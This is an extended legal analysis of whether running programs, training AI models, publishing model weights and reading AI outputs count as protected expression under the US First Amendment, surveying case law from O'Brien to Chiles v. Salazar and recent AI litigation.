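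Their best point about the files themselves comes from the complaint: "They do not self-execute. They are mere information stores." To get a gun, somebody has to find more software, buy a printer and materials, and decide to go ahead. That is a good reason to treat posting a file differently from making a weapon. But if a stored file is harmless because nothing has happened yet, the state's interest begins when somebody runs it, and a person who wanted First Amendment protection for running a program could hardly use the same argument.

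The petition, No. 26-184, was still undecided in early December 2026. New Jersey waived its right to respond on September 18, but the Court asked for a response six days later. Edwards notes that this can happen at the request of a single justice. The state filed its brief opposing review on November 25, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices could take the case without saying anything about code, because the petition also raises a dispute over whether the lawsuit belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

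### Tornado Cash

The criminal case against Roman Storm more directly concerned running software. Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Users deposited cryptocurrency into a common pool and later withdrew it from a different address, which made the money hard to trace. In 2023, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. He asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing in part that they punished him for writing and publishing code.

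Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges against Storm in September 2024. Following *Corley*, which binds her court, she reasoned that the First Amendment may protect using code to convey ideas but does not protect using it to direct a computer to perform a function. She added that even if the conduct were partly expressive, the laws would survive intermediate scrutiny. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two.

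Her ruling is a trial judge's decision about facts very different from private computing. Prosecutors alleged that Storm had helped run a service that moved other people's money, including the proceeds of crime. A thief who used Tornado Cash to hide stolen funds was not sending anybody a message, and any First Amendment defence he had would apply equally to a bank transfer. The case suggests that an ordinary financial crime does not become speech when people commit it with software. We can infer little from it about someone who runs a program at home and affects nobody else.

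### Does code get too much protection?

Orin Kerr, a law professor, attacked the reasoning in *Junger* soon after the decision. In *Are We Overprotecting Code?* (2000), he points out that almost any act can teach an observer something. Robbing a bank shows an observer how to rob a bank, and kicking someone in the shins conveys the idea of a kick in the shins, but nobody has a constitutional right to do either. If code counts as speech merely because a programmer could learn from it, so does every physical act that somebody could learn from, and the category no longer distinguishes speech from other conduct.

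Krause adopted this argument and added examples from computing. For instance, legislatures may ban the distribution of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, even though a security student could learn from the code. She also used Kerr's point to reject *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score. She wrote that a score has no purely functional use because playing music is always expressive, whereas merely writing code can cause a purely inexpressive task to happen.

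That last step is wrong as a description of computers, because a program on a disk does nothing until someone runs it. The mistake matters because Kerr's examples also overlook the difference between publishing a program and running it. A bank robbery or a kick harms people in the course of teaching them, whereas posting a program usually harms nobody until another person decides to run it. Publishing code is more like publishing a manual on bank robbery, which American law ordinarily treats as speech.

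The best answer to Kerr is therefore that he is right about acts, but publishing code is not one of the acts he has in mind. Courts can hold that the First Amendment covers published code and still uphold sensible laws. Corley lost even though the amendment covered what he published, and the government easily passed intermediate scrutiny in Huang's case too. Treating code as speech at the outset mostly means that the state has to give reasons for restricting it.

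Kerr's side can reply that some programs, such as a worm that spreads by itself once released, need so little from the recipient that publishing them is nearly the same as running them. The Second Circuit had a milder case in mind when it discounted the user's click. Judges might also find a law content-based because it singles out programs by their purpose, and apply strict scrutiny, which parts of a law against ransomware might not survive. These are reasons for care with ready-to-run tools, but they do not justify presuming that a cryptographer's readable source code is a mere device until he proves otherwise.

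Kerr's argument is much stronger, though, when applied to a person who runs a program. Like his robber, that person is carrying out a plan rather than publishing one, and running the program would not become speech just because someone watching could learn from it.

### What follows for running a program

No federal appeals court in these cases had to decide whether a person who runs a program on his own machine, for his own purposes, is exercising free speech. The D.C. Circuit came closest in *Green*, where it treated breaking a digital lock as conduct. Other judges' passing remarks mostly point the same way. The judges in *Corley* excluded communication with a computer from protected speech, and Judge Bright in *Bernstein* withheld protection from code's function of controlling machines.

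A Supreme Court case about a telephone call supports the same division. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), somebody had illegally recorded a conversation between two union officials, and the recording ended up on the radio. The wiretapping laws restricted both disclosing such material and using it. The Court held that handing over the recording was like handing out a pamphlet, and contrasted this with a law about the "use" of what the recording contained, which would regulate conduct. By analogy, giving someone a program is disclosure and running it is use. (In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* the Court made a broader remark about creating information, which has more to do with what a program produces.)

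So instructing a machine is not enough to give someone a First Amendment claim, but it also doesn't remove a claim he would otherwise have. A player piano plays music by following holes punched in a roll of paper, without a pianist. If a city banned player pianos from performing protest songs, a court would not uphold the ban on the ground that the owner was only instructing a machine. Photographers also operate machines, and the First Amendment covers making photographs.

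The Third Circuit's factors leave room for this better than *Corley*'s flat rule, because courts applying them consider what a particular use of code is for. A processor does arithmetic both when a factory owner runs a program to control a furnace and when a film-maker runs one to render an animated scene, but only the film-maker is using it to express something. Justice Amy Coney Barrett made a related point about social media in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), writing that an algorithm might "simply implement human beings' inherently expressive choice". On that approach, someone challenging a ban on running a program would have to identify the expression that the run carries out or produces. The New Jersey resident who prints a pistol will find that difficult, because his run produces a weapon.

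## Is training or using an AI model a form of expression?

Several people might be expressing something with an AI model. A developer chooses the data, trains the model, and may publish its weights. A user gives the model a prompt (text or other input), and somebody reads the output. Lawyers who argue over whether AI is speech often treat these steps as one, but a court would have to consider the specific step that the law forbids.

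What the model does also matters, so it helps to test each argument on three models. One writes text. Another predicts the shape a protein folds into, which biologists use when designing drugs. The third turns pictures from a robot's cameras into commands for its motors. Developers train all three in much the same way, so an argument based only on how training works must apply equally to all of them.

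### The reader's claim

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, think the best argument for First Amendment coverage of AI output rests on the reader's rights. They accept that an AI program has no self to express and no constitutional rights. They also find it hard to say whether the developer is speaking, because its staff have neither written nor seen most of what the model produces. But the Supreme Court has often protected people who want to receive speech, even when the speaker's own rights are doubtful. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a federal law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, without deciding whether a foreign government had any. Dead authors have no rights, but a state could hardly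 ban Machiavelli's books on that ground. Volokh and colleagues argue that a law against chatbots discussing abortion would similarly deprive readers of arguments.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, expects vague duties on AI companies to deprive readers of lawful material. This is a response to the government, which might argue that readers are entitled only to whatever is left after it has regulated the companies. The paper relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, under a Los Angeles ordinance that did not require him to know what was in it. The Court reasoned that a seller who is liable for every book will stock fewer of them, and the public will lose lawful books too.

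Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that there can be no right to listen when nobody has spoken. In their view, the courts assumed in all the precedents that a human intended the message. A smoke alarm conveys information, and a park visitor may find deep meaning in a rock's shape, but neither gives anyone a First Amendment claim, so the city may remove the rock. They apply this argument to large general-purpose models, but allow that a developer who directs a model toward a particular message might be speaking.

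The rock is a poor comparison, though. A city removes a rock to clear a path, whereas a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the government would be aimed at what readers might come to believe. Atkinson and colleagues would give those readers a weak claim against it or none. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein also oppose broad speech rights for AI, but in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an article for the online legal magazine Lawfare, they accept that courts would rightly strike down such a law.

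### Whose speech is a model's answer?

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) contrasts chatbots with video games, which the Supreme Court has held to be protected. The creators of *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border guard for a totalitarian state, used the game to express their thoughts on the banality of evil. Chatbot developers, by contrast, want a system that can write about anything, including subjects they know nothing about, and it will often state opinions they would reject. Salib concludes that the chatbot's answers are no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are her parents'. They aren't the user's speech either, since she asked in order to hear something new, and the model itself has no rights.

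The remaining possible speaker is the company. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the First Amendment covers AI-generated content, in part because the Supreme Court has long protected corporate speech. Salib replies that a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people who make it up, so if none of those people is speaking, the corporation has no speech right to claim.

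Salib does not think a government could regulate AI outputs however it liked, though his title suggests it. He accepts that people have an interest in listening to speakers who lack rights, and in using tools that help them speak. Courts would review laws that burden these interests under intermediate scrutiny or a milder standard. Much of his disagreement with Volokh and colleagues is therefore about how strong the protection should be.

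Salib worries that full protection would defeat laws meant to prevent disasters. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a state may punish someone for encouraging crime only if he intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A developer whose model explains how to make a nerve agent usually has no such intent, and regulators want to act long before any attack is imminent. Salib also thinks that because developers can't control outputs precisely, a law to stop models from describing the nerve agent VX may have to cover tear gas and rat poison as well. A court applying strict scrutiny might find such a law too broad.

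Helen Norton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, proposes a way around part of this problem in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Norton on Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution* (2026). She assumes that a model's output is speech and that nobody can identify a human speaker. Courts often require proof of a speaker's state of mind, to avoid deterring valuable speech and to punish only people who deserve blame. Neither reason applies to a machine, so she would drop the requirement for AI output. She would keep doctrines that already depend on listeners' interests, such as commercial speech doctrine, which protects advertising that serves its audience unless it is misleading. The government could then act against dangerous outputs, but courts could still stop it from suppressing answers that merely embarrassed it.

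Norton's proposal gives regulators much less reason to worry about coverage, but it assumes that the output is speech, which Atkinson and colleagues dispute. It also applies only where there is no human speaker, and people often write with a model's help.

### Prompts and authorship

Users write most prompts in ordinary language but address them to a machine, and the judges in *Corley* thought commands to a processor were not speech. A prompt can contain much more than a command, though. A novelist may paste in a chapter, explain what is wrong with it, reject nine of the model's versions and rewrite the tenth. She is plainly speaking when she publishes the chapter. Even *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which holds that a listener's interest cannot by itself turn output into speech, accepts that human speech amplified through a language model keeps its protection.

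The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* gives a hypothetical at the other extreme. An inventor tells an automated system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and leaves it to choose the targets, write the attacks and post them. He has a political aim, but he hasn't composed any of the messages. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, proposes that judges examine the evidence in each case, including whether human prompts meaningfully shaped the results. He thinks the output of current chatbots is still linked to humans.

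The Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposal for a sharper rule, called "speech certainty", under which a person speaks only if he knows what he is saying when he says it. A chatbot's output would fail this test because nobody knows in advance exactly what it will write. Barthold objects that Jackson Pollock did not know where all his paint would land, and nobody doubts that the First Amendment covers his paintings. But Pollock looked at the canvas before he exhibited it, while the inventor has not read his swarm of posts. Reading a text and deciding to put it forward seems a better sign of authorship than predicting each word.

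Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, points to a practical problem with protecting only human authorship. Website operators usually see only the text. Software for detecting machine writing is unreliable, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023. An identity check proves that a person exists, but not that she wrote what she posted. Branum fears that officials would make everybody prove they are human before posting, which would end much anonymous speech.

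This is a serious objection to a rule that platforms must apply to millions of posts. It is weaker against a ban on running particular computations, because a prosecutor would bring a case against one person about one machine. Branum accepts that a court can determine authorship in an individual lawsuit, where it can examine the prompts and the editing.

### A right to create information

The First Amendment can protect the act of recording even before anyone shares the result. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), the police had arrested Simon Glik for filming officers on Boston Common, and the First Circuit held that the First Amendment protected his filming. Other federal appeals courts have reached similar results about video and sound recordings. The courts reason that people cannot share a video that the state has stopped them from making. Volokh and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI models,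 which they regard as tools for creating speech, like cameras.

A broader version of the argument comes from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, mainly to stop drug companies from using them to market to doctors. The state argued that the records were a commodity like any other. The Supreme Court struck the law down and remarked that creating and disseminating information is speech for First Amendment purposes. In a passage Barthold quotes, it also called facts "the beginning point for much of the speech" that advances knowledge. A developer could argue that the remark about creating information covers both training and using a model, because training creates information in the form of weights and each later use creates more.

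There are good reasons to doubt that the rule in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) protects every act of creating information. Vermont had singled out marketers and what they wanted to say. That was enough to decide the case, so the Court did not need to consider whether some information might fall outside the rule. Kerr's point about bank robbery applies here too, since a chemist who makes a new nerve agent to test its toxicity also creates information. The Court has not protected every way of learning things, either. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), it held that a citizen who wanted to travel to Cuba to inform himself had no First Amendment right to go.

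Training a model is also further from publication than filming on a phone is. Glik could have shown his video to somebody a minute later. A developer spends months producing a model that strangers will use for their own purposes, which is more like manufacturing cameras than filming. Restricting training could still restrict speech, because a government can control what people say by controlling the machines they say it with, as England did by licensing presses. But a press does little except print, whereas people use a general-purpose AI model to write essays, operate software and design molecules. The comparison with the press is therefore good for a model that people use mainly for writing, and gets weaker the more they use it for other things.

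### Are the weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares a small model's source code with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. Programmers use source code to explain things to each other, as the judges in *Bernstein* and *Junger* stressed, but people mostly use weights to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein considers the objection that raw scientific data, such as seismograph output, is just as unreadable and may still be protected. He replies that weights serve mainly to operate the model and only incidentally to describe anything.

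He allows two exceptions. Somebody might publish weights as a protest, and a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all. He thinks the second problem is small because most people use models on a company's servers and never need the weights. But someone who wants to run a model in private on her own computer does need them, so the restriction would still affect her.

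Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He points out that a model's weights are data, not instructions. A digital photograph is also a list of numbers that nobody can read until software decodes it, yet the First Amendment covers photographs. He also argues that speech doesn't have to convey a distinct idea, since courts protect instrumental music. Developers also make editorial choices in choosing training data. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models must satisfy strict scrutiny.

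The photograph shows that unreadable numbers can be speech. But decoding a photograph recovers one picture that the photographer took, whereas a language model's output depends on the question, and its developers never foresaw most of the answers. This difference helps Rozenshtein's argument. Paradis has a stronger argument about editorial choice. A law that forbade developers to train on a particular newspaper, or made them include a ruling party's speeches, would be an attempt to control opinion through the model. Chinese regulators already review training data for this purpose.

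The training ban would not restrict that choice, because a developer could train on whatever it liked up to 10^26 operations. Paradis would answer that a limit on size is still a limit on expression, just as a law capping the resolution of photographs would limit expression even if it applied to every subject. That is a fair point about a rule written only for language models, but the training ban applies equally to models of weather or proteins. Paradis expressly excludes protein models from his argument, treating them like any other scientific data.

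A court could also treat sharing a model's weights differently from sharing its outputs. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, argue that sharing weights is conduct, while recognising that people who read a model's outputs may have rights as listeners. On that view, a state could restrict the distribution of weights fairly easily but would need a fuller justification for restricting the model's outputs.

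### What judges have decided so far

The best-known ruling on chatbot output left open whether it is speech. After a 14-year-old boy died by suicide following months of conversations with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI, his mother sued Google and Character Technologies, which ran the service. The companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, partly on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", and that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model were speech.

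*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls that sentence clearly wrong, but also suggests why the judge was unpersuaded. As she described their argument, the companies relied on their users' right to receive the words and avoided saying who had spoken them, which would have let them deny being publishers in other lawsuits. Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights. She also confined the product liability claims to defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than ideas expressed in it. The case settled in January 2026, so she never returned to the question, and her order does not bind other judges.

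A ruling on California's AB 2013 concerns training more directly. Since January 2026 this law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the state was forcing it to speak. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he thought the law probably compelled only commercial speech, because it gives customers information about a product. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* reports that he applied intermediate scrutiny and found the law would probably survive it.

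The speech in that case was the summary. A food company can make the same complaint about having to list its ingredients, and nobody infers from this that cooking is speech. Bernal's decision was also provisional. He faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports, but LawAI, a research institute, notes his warning that the company could still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

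Neither judge had to decide whether the First Amendment gives developers a right to train models or users a right to run them. Some people would like a court to decide this. The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball asking which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

### The three models compared

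Without such a ruling, the best guide is how far the people who disagree about AI in general would still agree about particular computations.

| Computation | How lawyers would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| A writer revises an essay with a model and publishes it | Expressive, by nearly everyone |
| An artist generates pictures, chooses one and exhibits it | Expressive, by nearly everyone |
| A user reads a model's answer to a political question | Disputed, mainly over how much protection she gets |
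| An automated system writes and posts messages that no person reads first | Disputed |
| A developer trains a text model | Disputed |
| A biologist reads a model's prediction of a protein's shape | Disputed |
| A laboratory machine makes a protein directly from a model's output | Conduct, by nearly everyone |
| A robot stacks boxes, or a developer trains it to | Conduct, by nearly everyone |

All the arguments for coverage apply reasonably well to the text model, because people read its output and write with it, and its developer chose its training data. Salib's objection is strongest when no one adopts the model's words as their own.

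The protein model is harder to classify. A Lawfare article lists protein design among the "entirely non-expressive purposes" of AI. Yet a biologist learns something from a predicted structure, and the fact that most people can't read it doesn't rule out expression, a point the judges in *Junger* made about musical scores. The reader's claim therefore seems to cover it. But people learn something from a thermometer too, and Volokh and colleagues write of "meaningful communication" and of models designed to produce content for people to understand, which suggests a narrower claim. A biologist who publishes the structure is certainly speaking, but whether the state may stop her from working it out is at least as much a question of freedom of thought as of speech.

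Nobody reads the robot model's output, so there is no listener to protect. Its developer made choices about the training data, though, and Barthold thinks a human choice at any stage is enough if the end product is expressive. Stacked boxes are not expressive, but a dance performed by a robot might be.

The robot example also points to a weakness in Paradis's argument. Engineers build some robot controllers by further training a language model on recordings of robots moving. If weights are speech because a developer made them out of text, such a controller is speech even when it is stacking boxes. Paradis would presumably not want that result, so he needs to consider what people use the weights for as well as where they came from. Considering use creates a problem for a developer who challenges the training ban, because a run above 10^26 operations may produce one model that drafts speeches,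 designs proteins and steers machines. Nobody knows when the run starts how much of each the model will do.

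## What must a US government prove when a ban on conduct also limits expression?

A city may ban outdoor fires, and the ban applies to a protester who burns a flag. A ban on burning flags in protest would stop the same fire, but the city would have to prove much more. When a law restricts a partly expressive act, American judges mainly ask whether the government's reason would still make sense if the act communicated nothing. If it would, they usually apply intermediate scrutiny, and otherwise strict scrutiny.

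### The burned draft card

On March 31, 1966, David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their draft cards on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. The year before, Congress had made it a crime to knowingly destroy or mutilate a draft card. O'Brien told the jury that he had burned his in public so that other people would reconsider their position on the draft.

A federal appeals court found the 1965 law unconstitutional. A regulation already required men to carry their cards at all times, so the judges thought Congress must have been aiming at protesters. The Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). The justices doubted that conduct becomes speech whenever somebody means to express an idea by it, but they assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment applied. They then set out four requirements for a law that restricts conduct combining speech with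 something else:

- The government has the constitutional power to make the rule. Congress may raise armies, so it may register men for a draft and issue cards to them.
- The rule furthers an important or substantial interest. The card proved that a man had registered, gave him his file number and the address of his draft board, and reminded him to report a change of address. Destroying cards also made forgeries harder to trace.
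- That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression. A man who burned his card alone in his kitchen would have broken the same law and caused the draft system the same trouble.
- The restriction on expression is no greater than the interest requires. Congress had banned the destruction of cards and nothing more, and the justices could think of no narrower rule that would keep the cards available.

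The Court gave *Stromberg v. California* (1931) as an example of a ban that fails this test. In that case, it had struck down a ban on displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organised government. Any harm from such a flag comes only from what people understand it to mean, so California could not claim an interest unrelated to expression.

*O'Brien* is weakest in its treatment of Congress's motives. A Senate committee had complained about "dissident persons who disapprove of national policy", which sounds like an objection to the protest. The Court answered that one legislator's reasons for making a speech may not be shared by the hundreds of others who vote, and that Congress could pass the same law again after a wiser speech. A legislature that wants to silence protesters can therefore go a long way toward doing so by drafting a neutral law and not stating its reasons.

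Justice John Marshall Harlan joined the opinion but said he would still consider a First Amendment claim in the rare case where a law meets all four requirements yet leaves a speaker with no other lawful way to reach a significant audience. O'Brien's was not such a case, because he had plenty of other ways to oppose the war.

### When there is nothing expressive about the conduct

In autumn 1982, a deputy sheriff went undercover at the adult bookshop in the *Arcara* case, in Kenmore, New York. He saw customers engaging in sex acts in view of the proprietor, and men offered him sex for money at least four times. Under state law, a building used for prostitution is a public health nuisance, and a court can close it for a year. New York's highest court applied the *O'Brien* test and refused to allow the closure, because an order against the prostitution alone would not have affected the bookselling.

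The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), holding that the New York judges should not have applied the test. O'Brien had been trying to convey something, whereas the sexual activity in the shop had no element of protected expression. Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out that almost any penalty limits somebody's speech a little. A thief in prison can't speak in public places, and a person who has paid damages has less money for political advertisements, but neither has a First Amendment claim as a result.

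Burger recognised two situations in which courts should apply First Amendment scrutiny to a law about conduct. One is the situation in *O'Brien*, where the government punishes conduct that has a significant expressive element. The other arises when a law about non-expressive activity inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. Minnesota, for example, had taxed large quantities of newsprint and ink, and newspapers bore nearly all the tax. The Court had struck that tax down in 1983.

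Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, concurring in *Arcara*, thought it would be absurd to hold otherwise, because even arresting a newscaster for a traffic violation would then require a First Amendment analysis. But she would have viewed the case differently if a city had used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop because of its books. Burger agreed that an owner who could prove such a motive might have a claim of selective prosecution. An official's motive for enforcing a law can therefore help a challenger even where a legislator's motive for passing it would not.

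### When a law about conduct restricts speech

Some laws are mostly about conduct but also apply to people who only speak. California prosecuted Paul Cohen for wearing a jacket with a vulgar anti-draft slogan in a courthouse corridor. The charge was disturbing the peace, which people usually do by brawling or shouting. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court treated the prosecution as punishment for the slogan and overturned his conviction.

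A harder case concerned the federal law that forbids giving "material support" to foreign organisations that the Secretary of State has designated as terrorist. Support includes money and weapons, but also "training" and "expert advice or assistance". The Humanitarian Law Project and others wanted to help two designated groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, with peaceful activities. For example, they planned to teach PKK members how to use international law to settle disputes.

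In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the government argued that it was regulating conduct and asked for the *O'Brien* test. The Supreme Court refused because the plaintiffs would break the law only by speaking, and whether they broke it depended on what they said. They could share general knowledge with the PKK, but teaching its members a specific skill was a crime. The Court still upheld the law in June 2010 by a vote of six to three, and the ruling lets the government forbid even legal services and advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*.

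Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that peaceful help could free a group's other resources for violence and give the group legitimacy. *Political Speech in the 21st Century* (Heins, 2013) contrasts this reasoning with the Court's older decisions on guilt by association, which protected people who joined an organisation without sharing its unlawful aims. Roberts distinguished those cases because the plaintiffs could still join the PKK, and could praise it as much as they liked if they did so independently. The law forbade only help given to the group or in coordination with it. Without that limit, the legitimacy argument would justify banning a favourable newspaper article.

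The Supreme Court never named the level of scrutiny it was applying in *Holder*, but in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) it described the case as one that called for strict scrutiny. *Chiles* is now the Court's fullest account of when a ban on conduct restricts speech. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, with penalties of a fine, probation or loss of their licence. It expressly allowed them to support a client's "identity exploration" or to assist a gender transition. Two lower courts held that Colorado was regulating professional conduct and applied only rational-basis review.

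On March 31, 2026 the justices reversed by eight votes to one. Colorado had argued that its law mostly covered conduct, such as treatment with electric shocks. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the question was whether the law regulated speech "in the case at hand", and that Chiles had only spoken. He allowed that a state may restrict speech incidentally in two ways. It may punish speech closely tied to a separate crime, such as an offer to sell contraband, and it may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message, as with the ban on outdoor fires.

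Colorado could not use either argument. Chiles's clients were free to try to change themselves, and the state conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give them the same advice, so her speech was not part of any crime. The state was also regulating what she said, because it permitted one view and forbade the opposite. Judges call this viewpoint discrimination and almost never allow it.

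Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, regarded the therapy as a medical treatment and thought a state's power to ban harmful treatments should extend to those a therapist delivers by talking. She cited research that linked the therapy to depression and suicidal thoughts. Gorsuch answered that American psychiatrists officially classified homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. Under Jackson's reasoning, a state in that era could have banned therapists from telling gay patients that nothing was wrong with them.

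That answer is strong where professionals disagree about values or where their consensus may change, but it is less persuasive for advice that is simply dangerous, such as telling a diabetic to stop taking insulin. A patient injured by such advice can sue for malpractice. Gorsuch did not object to such suits, partly because the patient must prove the injury and its cause. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, left open the possibility of further regulation. She wrote that a rule about what therapists may say that did not favour one side of a debate would raise "a different and more difficult question", and that the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny where there was no real risk of officials suppressing ideas.

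The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply stricter scrutiny. Colorado's ban on physical techniques was not at issue because Chiles had not challenged it. Such a ruling protects a particular person's speech and can leave most of a statute in force.

### How much evidence is enough?

Two decisions from 2025 show what the Supreme Court will accept under intermediate scrutiny. In 2024 Congress barred companies in the United States from distributing or maintaining TikTok, a video app with over 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of the American operation. The Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The justices were unsure whether a rule about who owns a company restricts speech, but assumed that it did.

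The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the TikTok law because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, a goal unrelated to what the videos showed. The Court also noted that TikTok could not have escaped the law by changing its content. This is a useful sign that a law is content-neutral, since a company punished for its message can usually avoid the penalty by dropping the message.

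The government had evidence that TikTok could collect users' locations, private messages and keystroke patterns, and the names and photographs in their contact lists. Chinese law could compel ByteDance to hand over data, and China had spent years accumulating information on Americans. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to use the app for spying because it had better methods. The justices required Congress only to draw a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, not to have proof that China had ever used the app for spying.

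TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing. The Court held that under intermediate scrutiny the government does not have to choose the least restrictive measure. This standard is looser than the wording of *O'Brien* suggests. The government's case was stronger because officials had spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with ByteDance before concluding that it would not work.

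The government's second reason for the law was that China might covertly manipulate what Americans saw. The Court did not rely on this reason because it concluded from the record that Congress would have acted on the data problem alone. Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, since "covert content manipulation" can be another name for editorial discretion. He also doubted that the law was content-neutral, but thought it would survive even if it was not.

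*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided that June, concerned a Texas law requiring commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The law depended on content, and adults have a right to see most of that material, but the Court still applied intermediate scrutiny, by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep children from material that is obscene for them, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so and burdens adults only incidentally.

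The evidence in *Paxton* was mostly about common practice. Shops already ask for proof of age before selling alcohol or tobacco, more than twenty other states had passed similar laws for websites, and online businesses already used the methods that Texas allowed. Thomas did not require Texas to prove that software filters on children's devices would work less well than age checks. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a similar federal law and kept it blocked because filters might be a less restrictive alternative. Kagan, dissenting in *Paxton*, would have applied strict scrutiny too, but said Texas might be able to satisfy it.

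### Unlikely but enormous harms

The Supreme Court once had a formula for deciding when the government could restrict speech to prevent a disaster that might never happen. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), it upheld the convictions of eleven leaders of the American Communist Party for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson's opinion adopted Judge Learned Hand's test, under which courts ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid it.

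To apply the discount, a judge multiplies the probability of a harm by its gravity and weighs the result against the loss of speech. A one-in-ten chance of a thousand deaths gets the same weight as a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred million deaths, because both come to a hundred expected deaths. But nobody can tell a court whether the chance of a revolution is one in a thousand or one in a million, and if the harm is grave enough, the choice between those guesses decides the case. Vinson made the government's task even easier by holding that it need not wait until a plot was about to be carried out. Judge Warren's comparison of risks in the hydrogen bomb case also depended on a guess about the probability of an enormous harm.

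In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court replaced the formula for advocacy. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television crew to film a rally at which he talked of possible "revengeance" against the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Court unanimously reversed the conviction and adopted the test that worries Salib, under which a state may punish advocacy only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The test doesn't consider how serious the harm would be, so a prosecutor can't make up for a danger being remote by showing that it would be terrible.

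*Brandenburg* did not expressly overrule *Dennis*, and it covers only advocacy. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Court applied Hand's formula to a judge's order forbidding reporters to publish evidence before a murder trial, and struck the order down. In *Holder*, the majority did not ask whether teaching international law to the PKK would cause imminent violence, because the plaintiffs wanted to train a particular group and the government was not prosecuting them for urging anyone to commit a crime.

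Courts today are more lenient toward the government's predictions in security cases. Roberts explained in *Holder* that courts should respect officials' informed judgement because they face evolving threats, information is hard to obtain and the effect of particular conduct is hard to assess. The justices quoted that passage in *TikTok*. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in his *Holder* dissent, quoted in EBSCO's guide to the case, that the government had offered "general assertion" where it owed specific evidence. His criticism fits *Holder* better than *TikTok*, where the government had a detailed public record and the justices declined to consider the classified evidence it had also submitted.

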